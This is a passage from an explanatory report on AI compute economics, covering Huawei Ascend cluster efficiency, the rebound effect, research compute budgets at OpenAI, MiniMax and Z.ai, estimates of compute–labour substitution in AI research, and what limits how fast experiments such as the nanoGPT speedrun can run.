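| Huawei Atlas 950, one cabinet | 64 | 31.1 | 100 | 0.31 |

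CloudMatrix is 1.7 times as fast as the GB200 rack but needs 3.9 times the power, so it uses about 2.3 times as much power for the same speed. Patel and colleagues put that figure at 2.5 times, and at 1.9 times for the same memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model generates text.

Connecting so many chips uses a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's sales database lists the Ascend 910C at 700 watts, so 384 of them draw up to 269 kilowatts, less than half of the system's total. The rest powers host processors, switches and other equipment, including 6,912 optical transceivers that carry data between chips and racks.

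The newer cabinet looks less efficient than CloudMatrix in BF16. One reason may be that 100 kilowatts is the most the cabinet can draw rather than its normal use, since Huawei gives the same figure for its power supply. Epoch AI (2026), in an analysis of Huawei's plans, reports that the company also cut the area of each processor die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. BF16 speed per chip fell from about 780 to 486 TFLOP/s. Huawei made up for this with shorter number formats, in which a cabinet reaches 58.8 PFLOP/s (FP8) and 114.1 PFLOP/s (FP4). Even in FP4, the cabinet's 1.14 TFLOP per joule is less than a quarter of the GB200 rack's rate.

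Huawei's product page lists a maximum of 1,024 chips per Atlas 950 system. At 100 kilowatts per cabinet, a system that size would draw about 1.6 megawatts. Huawei originally planned a larger version, which Lockwood describes as having 8,192 chips in 128 computing cabinets, plus 32 communications cabinets. The computing cabinets alone would need 12.8 megawatts.

In September 2026, Huawei also presented the Atlas 960E, which is designed to reach the same 8 exaFLOP/s in FP8 with 4,096 chips. It replaces 48,000 separate optical modules with 5,500 units placed close to the chips. It requires Ascend 960 chips, which are due in 2027.

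By that month, customers had installed more than 1,000 Ascend clusters, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). If each were a full CloudMatrix system, 1,000 clusters would draw 0.56 GW, excluding building cooling, and have the computing capacity of about 300,000 H100s. That is less than a fifth of the capacity of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. GB200 racks drawing the same power would have 2.3 times the capacity of the Ascend clusters.

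Larger clusters give a customer a more powerful single machine, but they don't increase the number of chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while NVIDIA's output will be equivalent to 23 million H100s. The main obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

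If each chip and its share of the system draw roughly 1.5 kilowatts, Huawei's whole output for 2026 would need about 2.2 gigawatts before cooling. Halving that power use would save China about a gigawatt of electricity but wouldn't add any computing power, while more memory would add a lot.

### The rebound effect

When a more efficient machine makes a service cheaper or more plentiful, people tend to use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use takes more energy than the efficiency gain saved, total energy consumption rises, which is called the Jevons paradox.

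AI's electricity use has grown quickly despite better chips. OpenAI's electrical power rose 9.5-fold while its computing power per gigawatt rose 1.8-fold. According to Epoch AI, the power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Ostrovsky projects that if the trend continues, US AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 GW for all of US industry in 2025.

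These figures do not prove that efficiency caused the growth, because power use would also have risen if chips had stayed the same while models improved and gained users. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. Ostrovsky argues that larger models have outweighed the savings from efficient hardware and software, because these models are more capable and attract more customers.

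Lower electricity bills alone are too small a saving to explain it. If power is 10–15% of total cost, doubling efficiency makes computing only 5–7.5% cheaper. For electricity use to stay level, customers would have to respond to that small price cut by doubling their demand:

**required elasticity = ln 2 ÷ −ln(0.925 to 0.95) = 9 to 14**

Each 1% fall in price would have to raise demand by about 9% to 14%, far more than it does for most goods. New chips also lower the hardware cost per operation, which affects the price of computing more, but that saving comes from speed and manufacturing as well as efficiency.

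The rebound is much stronger where power is scarce. If a site has more work than its power supply can handle, the owner uses every watt saved to run more chips, so electricity use does not fall and the rebound is 100%. Total power use can rise only if someone also builds new supply, which depends on demand and investment.

OpenAI's revenue fits this pattern, staying at about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years while computing per gigawatt grew 1.8-fold. Annualised revenue per H100-equivalent fell from about $19,400 to $11,500. OpenAI therefore did more computing for each dollar it earned, whether for research, free users or longer answers. Lower prices could have had the same effect, so these figures cannot show how much of the change was a rebound.

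### Growth under a fixed power limit

A cap on megawatts would slow the growth in computing power without stopping it. If OpenAI had stayed at 1.9 GW after 2025, its fleet could still have grown as fast as it replaced old chips with better ones:

**fleet after *t* years = 1.74 million × (annual efficiency growth)^*t***

The next table uses the recent 16-bit growth rate of about 1.3× a year and Epoch AI's longer-run rate of 1.4×.

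| Years after the cap | Fleet at 1.3× a year | Fleet at 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 million | 3.4 million |
| 5 | 6.5 million | 9.4 million |
| 10 | 24 million | 50 million |

Under this cap, another 17-fold increase would take 8 to 11 years, compared with two years when OpenAI could also add power. Computing power would still grow a great deal, but regulators and researchers would have several years between increases that recently came within a single year.

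The table assumes that the whole fleet becomes more efficient at the same rate as new chips. But about two-thirds of OpenAI's 1.9 GW arrived in 2025. If the company kept those chips for five years, they would use most of that power until 2030, and growth would be much slower at first. To match the table's growth, OpenAI would have to discard working chips early, losing their remaining value on top of paying for new ones.

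## Research budgets at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai: whether more compute speeds up research

AI companies use only part of their computing power for research. Spending records show that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai used most of that part for work other than final training runs. It is harder to establish whether more research compute would speed up progress, because research also depends on people's time and judgement.

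### How much goes to final training

Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Both Chinese companies disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final training | Everything else |
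|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated how many operations each released model took to train and converted them to dollars:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

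They assumed that most models were trained on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, that utilisation was mostly 15–35%, and that an hour on one GPU cost $1.50 to $3.00. Under these assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. To get error ranges, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each draw used one price and one set of utilisation rates for all the models, so errors in these assumptions do not cancel out across models.

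MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because of its video-generation model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put the model's training cost at $5 million to $51 million, or 4% to 36% of the company's research compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%). That is a lower bound, because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its reported total covers fees to outside computing providers but not research on its own hardware.

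These figures are shares of spending. Final training's share of computing operations would be higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently than long training runs do: jobs fail, and hardware sits idle while researchers fix bugs. If experiments reached half the utilisation of final training, final training would still account for a minority of operations at all three companies, about 18% at OpenAI, 37% at MiniMax and 22% at Z.ai.

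### What the rest buys

The remaining money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the company never releases. Not all of this spending tests ideas, so OpenAI's 90% is an upper limit on the share that does.

AI labs now also use research compute to run AI models that do work such as coding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's 2024 budget predates that shift.

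A company that copies others' discoveries should need fewer experiments of its own. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final training fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show a pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final training, so copying has not removed their need for experiments.

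### Why a large share does not prove a bottleneck

The 90% figure compares compute used for experiments with compute used for final training. It suggests that OpenAI expected the last dollar spent on each to be worth about the same. Because the figure leaves out researchers' pay, it does not show whether another dollar spent on compute would have helped more than another dollar spent on salaries.

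Compute's share of all research spending, including salaries, is more informative. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is 59–75% at leading laboratories, with a central figure of 67%. Cunningham and colleagues interpret such a share by assuming that a company buys its inputs in the most cost-effective mix and that doubling all of them doubles its research effort. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input grows by 1%. At a 67% share, 1% more compute would raise research effort by 0.67%.

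This rule covers only small changes. For large ones, the effect also depends on how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The rule also fails if a company cannot buy what it wants. A laboratory that cannot find enough top researchers to hire will spend a large share of its budget on compute even if labour is its real constraint.

### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily compute can replace researchers. When the price of compute falls by 1% relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs increases its compute per researcher by σ%. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute as it gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much the other adds to research output.

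Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research. Their model combines research compute *K* and labour *L* into research effort *F*:

***F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

Here γ is the weight of compute. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to *F*^λ, where λ is at most 1 because people working in parallel may duplicate each other's work. The rate also depends on how good the algorithms already are, so the model allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

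Whitfill and Wu compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then tried a version in which experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. It replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

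A simplified example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose the price of an operation falls fourfold while wages stay the same, and a laboratory responds by giving each researcher 36 times as much compute. Measured in raw compute,

σ = ln 36 ÷ ln 4 = 2.58

Now suppose the laboratory's largest training run also grew 36-fold. Each researcher can then run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before, even though each experiment costs nine times as much (36 ÷ 4). The laboratory has not replaced experiments with more labour, so σ is zero.

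### How far to trust the two results

Both results survived most of Whitfill and Wu's checks.

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimate in the last row, 0.89, is below 1 rather than above it, although the paper describes the results as similar in every check. Its standard error is about 0.1, so it is compatible with σ = 1 but not with strong substitution. The raw-compute result therefore depends heavily on how one prices compute.

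Research compute is the weakest part of the data. The companies do not publish it, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research for every dollar on final training that year. The two sources probably define research and training differently. A ratio that is wrong by a constant factor would not change σ, but one that drifted over time could distort both estimates.

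Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute is a particular problem for the near-frontier version, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Once the regression accounts for training compute, the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices. An estimate near zero means that headcount hardly responded, which is weak evidence about what experiments contribute.

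The other data also involve guesswork. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which GPUs each company used each year.

Still, one reason to take the near-frontier version seriously is that adding training compute to the regression completely changed the result. That should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

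### What 40% more compute would do

Leading chips have become about 40% more efficient each year, so suppose a laboratory gets 40% more experiment compute and keeps the same researchers. This example gives compute Ho and Whitfill's weight of 67% and sets the starting values of compute and researchers to 1.

Under perfect complements, effort equals whichever input is smaller. If the two were in balance, effort stays at 1 and the extra chips add nothing. The Cobb-Douglas case, in which σ is exactly 1, gives

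1.4^0.67 = 1.25

For strong substitutes, with σ = 2.58 and therefore ρ = 0.61, the result is

(0.67 × 1.4^0.61 + 0.33)^(1/0.61) = 1.26

The last column of the next table repeats the calculation for a 17-fold increase, the growth of OpenAI's whole fleet in two years.

| | σ | Effort with 1.4× the compute | Effort with 17× the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements, in balance | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
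| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 1.25 | 6.7 |
| Strong substitutes | 2.58 | 1.26 | 10.1 |

A 40% increase in compute has nearly the same effect whether σ is 1 or 2.58, because the effect of a small change depends mostly on the weight of compute. The value of σ makes a large difference only when compute grows many times over.

Perfect complements can also give the opposite result. If a laboratory had enough researchers for ten projects but compute for only seven, 40% more compute would allow nearly ten, and effort would rise by the full 40%. With perfect complements, the value of better chips depends entirely on which input is scarce.

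If research effort depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, and the laboratory also makes its final training run 40% larger, each of these experiments needs 40% more compute and the laboratory can run only as many as before. Research effort then does not rise, whatever the value of σ, but the larger training run still produces a more capable model.

Since λ is at most 1, 25% more research effort speeds up algorithmic improvement by at most 25%, and by less if researchers duplicate work.

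### The case for testing ideas at large scale

Small experiments can miss an idea whose benefit appears only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the most important advances were of this kind.

The researchers began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, they trained small models with and without individual improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but the improvements overlapped, and together they made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Even with generous allowances for methods they had not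 tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

They then compared how performance improved with scale for the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017, and the Transformer, which today's models use. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending this trend to the largest models of 2023 gives the early Transformer a 352-fold advantage in compute over the LSTM.

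A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the paper's result as algorithmic progress of 1.5× a year in small models and 2.5× in the largest.

Small experiments have also misled researchers about how to divide compute between model size and training data. An influential 2020 study recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Later work found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, and attributed the earlier study's error partly to the small size of its models.

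According to Epoch AI, the companies with the most compute produced many of the best-known advances, including modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models. But those companies can also afford to hire the best researchers, so their record does not show how much of their success came from compute and how much from talent. DeepSeek developed several widely noted methods with much less compute.

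Gundlach and colleagues' experiments weaken the argument that ideas need large tests. Their Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, but that was enough to show that the Transformer's lead grew with scale. A laboratory can look for the same pattern by training a series of small models and extending the trend. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the main changes to the Transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every scale they tested, so small experiments would have been enough to assess those changes. The 352-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation.

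### The case for choosing experiments better

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that enough skilled labour could make up for much of a compute shortage. Researchers with more time and better judgement could design more informative experiments, run them on smaller models and stop failing ones early. They could also make all the software run faster. Better algorithms also help, because a laboratory that needs half as much compute to reach a given capability can run twice as many experiments at that level.

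Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers about a hypothetical company in which every researcher was as good as the best one. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast as with researchers of median ability. The survey is small and records only opinions, but it concerns the quality of labour, which Whitfill and Wu's headcounts don't measure.

He also disputes the argument that progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, rising compute would have kept measured efficiency growing even while researchers found fewer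 new ideas.

Economists have estimated that σ is about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson thinks this is too low for AI research, because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. To show why, he calculates how much faster progress could become with unlimited labour and fixed compute. When σ is below 1, the limit is

**maximum speed-up = γ^(1/ρ)**

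Davidson gives compute and labour equal weight. The last column below uses Ho and Whitfill's 67% for compute instead.

| σ | Limit with equal weights | Limit with 67% for compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.71 | 6× | 2.7× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 7× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× | 55× |
| 1 | None | None |

Davidson considers a limit below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible, and concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. He infers σ from his judgement of the maximum speed, which he formed partly in conversations with AI researchers. The result also depends on the weights. At σ = 0.83, the heavier weight on compute cuts the limit from 32× to 7×, which he considers implausible. Forethought labels the post a rough research note, and Davidson accepts that compute could become a constraint much sooner than he expects.

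Other estimates of what extra labour can do also differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers the guess that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast. It puts the figure at about 8 times in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and takes Anthropic's own estimate to mean about 40 times. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a 33% weight for labour, doubling research effort would take about 8 times the labour. This result is only loosely comparable with the others, because overall progress also includes gains from larger training runs.

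### TasteVal: a direct test of experiment choice

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute good research choices can save. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The AI model or human expert being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI model wrote the code in every run. Each attempt had one H100 and up to 40 hours of GPU time.

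The team recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. A model that needed 20 GPU-hours to match a score the expert reached in 40 would have a compute multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

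If chips improve by 40% a year, they would take about two and a half years to improve by a factor of 2.3. The comparison with TasteVal's multiplier is closest for chips that run each experiment faster, because TasteVal allows only one experiment at a time and its multiplier measures time saved on the same hardware. A laboratory with twice as many chips would not necessarily get each answer sooner.

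The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, and its growth has not accelerated. One likely reason is that scores level off during a run, so a slightly better choice of experiments can reach the expert's final score much earlier.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace experiments. They made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting for results. It then often wrote down predictions in advance and set conditions for stopping an experiment. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18), while the total cost of a run rose 53%. This is the most direct evidence here that labour can replace experiment compute, but the interval includes no gain.

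Several features of the test limit what it can say about a leading laboratory:

- **The problem is given.** Participants did not have to decide which questions were worth studying. Anthropic has a separate test of judgement about research proposals, called TASTE, but human researchers agree with its answers only 77% of the time, so even specialists often differ on what is worth doing.
- **Success is easy to measure.** On four tasks, the team hid the scoring method and the data used to check progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the lower figure understates how the model compares with people under equal conditions.
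- **No one invented anything.** Among 540 final submissions from AI models, none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either.
- **Every experiment was small.** No participant had to predict whether a result from one H100 would hold in a training run on thousands of chips.

TasteVal supports Davidson's claim that better choices save compute within a fixed type of experiment. Because of its small scale, it cannot test Gundlach and colleagues' concern that the most valuable ideas look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale.

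### Experiments that could settle the question

Even a laboratory's internal records rarely isolate the effect of compute, because several inputs usually change together. The newsletter The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. AI agents may have helped, but the researchers also had more compute.

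Random assignment would separate the causes. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much the researchers improve an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. The next table shows the research effort each theory predicts, relative to a team with ordinary amounts of compute and labour, again with a 67% weight for compute.

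| | Twice the compute | Twice the labour | Twice both | 16 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements, in balance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1.59 | 1.26 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| Strong substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 1.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 4.4 |

Doubling one input would detect perfect complements, but it would barely separate the other two theories. Their predictions differ by only about 3%, far less than two teams of researchers would probably differ. A 16-fold increase in labour would separate them clearly, but hiring that many people for an experiment would be extremely expensive.

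Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human researchers in these experiments. An experimenter can run the same AI model many times from the same starting point, which also removes differences in skill between teams. The results might not apply to people, but they would be relevant to laboratories that increasingly rely on AI researchers. An even cheaper option is for a laboratory to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Their answers would be informed opinions, and they may have little experience of such large changes.

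Ho and Whitfill propose a way to test whether experiments must grow with frontier models, which none of these designs shows by itself. They suggest measuring how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. An experimenter could give every team the same total compute but limit each experiment to, say, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of a planned large run, depending on the team. Each team's best idea would then be tested in a full-size run. If the teams restricted to small experiments did as well as the others, near-frontier experiments would be less important than Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes. If they did worse, laboratories would need more experiment compute as their models grew. The final comparison needs several full-size runs, so only a few companies could afford it at the frontier.

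## The GPT-2 training race: what sets the time an experiment takes

Research speed depends on how long each experiment takes as well as how many experiments a laboratory can afford. Since 2024, a public contest called the modded-nanoGPT speedrun has recorded the time of one small experiment. Contestants train a language model on eight NVIDIA H100s until it predicts unseen web text as well as a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Keller Jordan set the target at a loss of 3.28 in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 4% on average.

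### Records on fixed hardware

The first entry took 45 minutes. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, when the time reached 1.43 minutes. In June 2026 an AI system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post by Wang (2026). The new record is 35 times as fast as the first entry, and because the chips are the same, the gain comes from software.

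*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* lists the early records, and these four steps made the largest difference among the first ten.

| Time before | Time after | Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 min | 31.4 min | Better learning rate and a new way to encode word positions | 1.43× |
| 31.4 min | 22.3 min | The Muon optimiser and improvements to it | 1.41× |
| 22.3 min | 15.2 min | Several changes to the network's design | 1.47× |
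| 10.8 min | 8.2 min | Extra connections between layers, and smaller changes | 1.32× |

Muon is an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. It adjusts each change so that a few directions do not dominate it. Contestants invented it for the speedrun, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Most of the other early gains came from known methods. By METR's classification, imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7 to the total speedup, adapted ideas 3.0 and new inventions 1.6.

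The contest therefore began with a period of catching up. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports a record of 3 minutes in January 2025, 15 times faster than about eight months earlier. From then until June 2026, the record time fell by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.8× a year. This later rate is a better guide to new progress, and it is still faster than the recent growth in chips' 16-bit efficiency, which is about 1.3× a year.

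The same code takes slightly different times even on identical chips. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that code with an official time of about 81.8 seconds took 85.9 seconds on a rented machine. This 5% difference is larger than most recent improvements, so comparisons have to use the same machine.

### Where the 700-fold estimate comes from

According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5× a year. This matches an estimate by one of them, Parker Whitfill, which METR gives as 707-fold on fixed hardware. The contest accounts for a factor of 31 up to March 2026. The remaining factor of 23 covers earlier years, which have no such public record. OpenAI also published few details of the original training.

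Whitfill's estimate also includes methods that let a chip do more operations per second, such as BF16 arithmetic and FlashAttention, which computes attention with fewer memory reads and writes. These shorten training without reducing the number of operations it needs. METR reports that Whitfill and Hans Gundlach agree that the number of operations needed fell by about 1.6–1.7× a year. That compounds to a 27- to 41-fold reduction over seven years, which leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for better use of the hardware.

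*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post from Gundlach's research team, estimates a gain of 1.61× a year with the training data held constant. It attributes nearly all of the contest's own gains to fewer operations, with everything else contributing a factor of only 1.1. The 1.1 is a net figure that relies on AI models' estimates of each entry's operations. A PyTorch upgrade and BF16 activations alone made training about 1.15 times as fast, so other changes must have used the chips less efficiently. Including better data and better use of it would raise the post's total from about 30-fold to 300-fold, but this depends on guesses about how many times GPT-2 was trained on each text.

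| What fell between 2019 and 2026 | Factor | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, with the same data | 27–41× | 1.6–1.7× |
| Operations, including better data | About 300× | 2.2× |
| Training time on fixed hardware | About 700× | 2.5× |
| Rental cost, including cheaper hardware | About 600× | 2.5× |

The last row comes from Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the code that the contest started from. Willison (2026) quotes his comparison of two runs. OpenAI's original run used 32 TPU v3 units for 168 hours and cost about $43,000, while Karpathy's used eight H100s for 3.04 hours and cost $73. At peak rates of 420 TFLOP/s per TPU unit and 990 per H100, the computing capacity reserved for the run fell about 94-fold. The remaining factor of six in the fall in cost came from cheaper capacity. This is only a rough check, because Karpathy matched a larger GPT-2 than the contest's and compared scores on 22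 benchmarks rather than the loss.

The 700-fold figure is thus a plausible estimate of how much faster the same chips finish the job, but it is too high as a measure of algorithmic efficiency. It also overlaps with chip progress, so multiplying it by a hardware trend that includes the move from FP32 to 16-bit arithmetic would count that move twice.

### Faster, more or larger experiments

Better chips can shorten experiments too. Rearranging the formula for operations done gives the length of a run:

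**time = operations ÷ (power × compute per watt × utilisation)**

Suppose a laboratory has one megawatt of site power for an experiment of 10²³ FLOP. That is enough for about 585 H100s. At 0.58 TFLOP per joule for the whole site and 40% utilisation, the run takes

10²³ ÷ (10⁶ × 0.58 × 10¹² × 0.4) = 431,000 seconds

or about five days. If compute per watt doubles, the laboratory can use the gain in three ways.

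| | Runs at once | FLOP per run | Days per run | Results in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chips | 1 | 10²³ | 5 | 6 |
| Faster | 1 | 10²³ | 2.5 | 12 |
| More | 2 | 10²³ | 5 | 12 |
| Larger | 1 | 2 × 10²³ | 5 | 6 |

Faster runs and more parallel runs give the same number of results, but faster runs let researchers learn from each result before choosing the next test. In a month, they can run 12 tests one after another instead of six pairs. Parallel runs work just as well when researchers know all the tests in advance, such as when they compare several learning rates. Larger runs give no extra results, but each one tests an idea closer to the scale of a released model. If model size and training data grow in equal proportion, doubling the operations makes each about 1.4 times as large.

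### Why more chips may not halve the time

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate gradients and update the weights. The steps must happen in order because each one needs the weights from the step before. djdumpling's contest entry took 1,450 steps of about 55 milliseconds each. Simply removing 30 steps from the earlier record saved 1.64 seconds, but the model then missed the target loss.

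One way to use more chips is to enlarge the batch. Gradients from a small batch are noisy, and a larger one makes each update more accurate, so training needs fewer steps. Once the gradient is accurate, extra text adds little. The critical batch size marks the change between these two conditions. In a model that OpenAI researchers published in 2018, a run with batch size *B* and critical batch size *B*c needs

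**steps = minimum steps × (1 + *B*c ÷ *B*)**

**tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + *B* ÷ *B*c)**

Training approaches the minimum number of steps when batches are very large, and the minimum number of tokens when they are very small. The next table assumes that the laboratory adds chips in proportion to batch size, so each step takes the same time.

| Batch size relative to critical | Steps relative to minimum | Tokens relative to minimum | Time saved by doubling chips and batch |
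|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 10% |

If the five-day run already used the critical batch size, doubling the number of chips would shorten it to 3.75 days instead of 2.5, and the run would process 50% more tokens. The critical batch size usually rises as the loss falls, so a large training run can make good use of more chips than a small experiment can.

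A laboratory can also keep the batch the same and divide each step among more chips. The chips must then exchange intermediate results, and all of them wait for the slowest. In the MLPerf results for Llama 2 70B, 64 times as many accelerators made training only about 14 times as fast. NVIDIA reports that 8,192 GB300 GPUs completed a training benchmark for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in 2.02 minutes. It also reports that bursts of traffic to a heavily used expert can collide on shared links and delay the other chips, and that its engineers needed special network routing to limit the waiting.

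These limits matter less when each chip gets faster. NVIDIA's B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and has 1.4 times the rated power, so a megawatt supports about 410 B200s instead of 585 H100s. A laboratory therefore gets more computing from fewer chips and does not need a larger batch, although memory and network speed must also increase. The critical batch size is a greater obstacle for a laboratory that grows by adding power and chips.

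### Reinforcement learning waits for answers

In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce answers to learn from before each update. The chips generate each answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed. A model learning to work as an agent also has to wait for tools, such as a program that tests its code.

In a made-up example, the longest answer in a batch has 50,000 tokens, generated at 100 tokens per second, and includes 40 tool calls of 10 seconds each.

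| Part of the step | Original chips | Chips twice as fast | Twice as many chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 500 s | 250 s | 500 s |
| Waiting for tools | 400 s | 400 s | 400 s |
| Updating the weights | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Total | 960 s | 680 s | 930 s |

Doubling the chips' arithmetic and memory speeds makes the step 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the number of chips barely shortens it, although the extra chips can generate more answers in the same time. Developers can reduce the waiting by starting new answers before the last update is finished. The model then learns partly from answers produced by an older version of itself, which can make training less stable.

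### Experiments that grow with frontier models

The speedrun's model and target are fixed, so every improvement shortens the run. But a laboratory that wants its experiments to resemble its next large model has to keep making those experiments larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4–5× a year since 2010.

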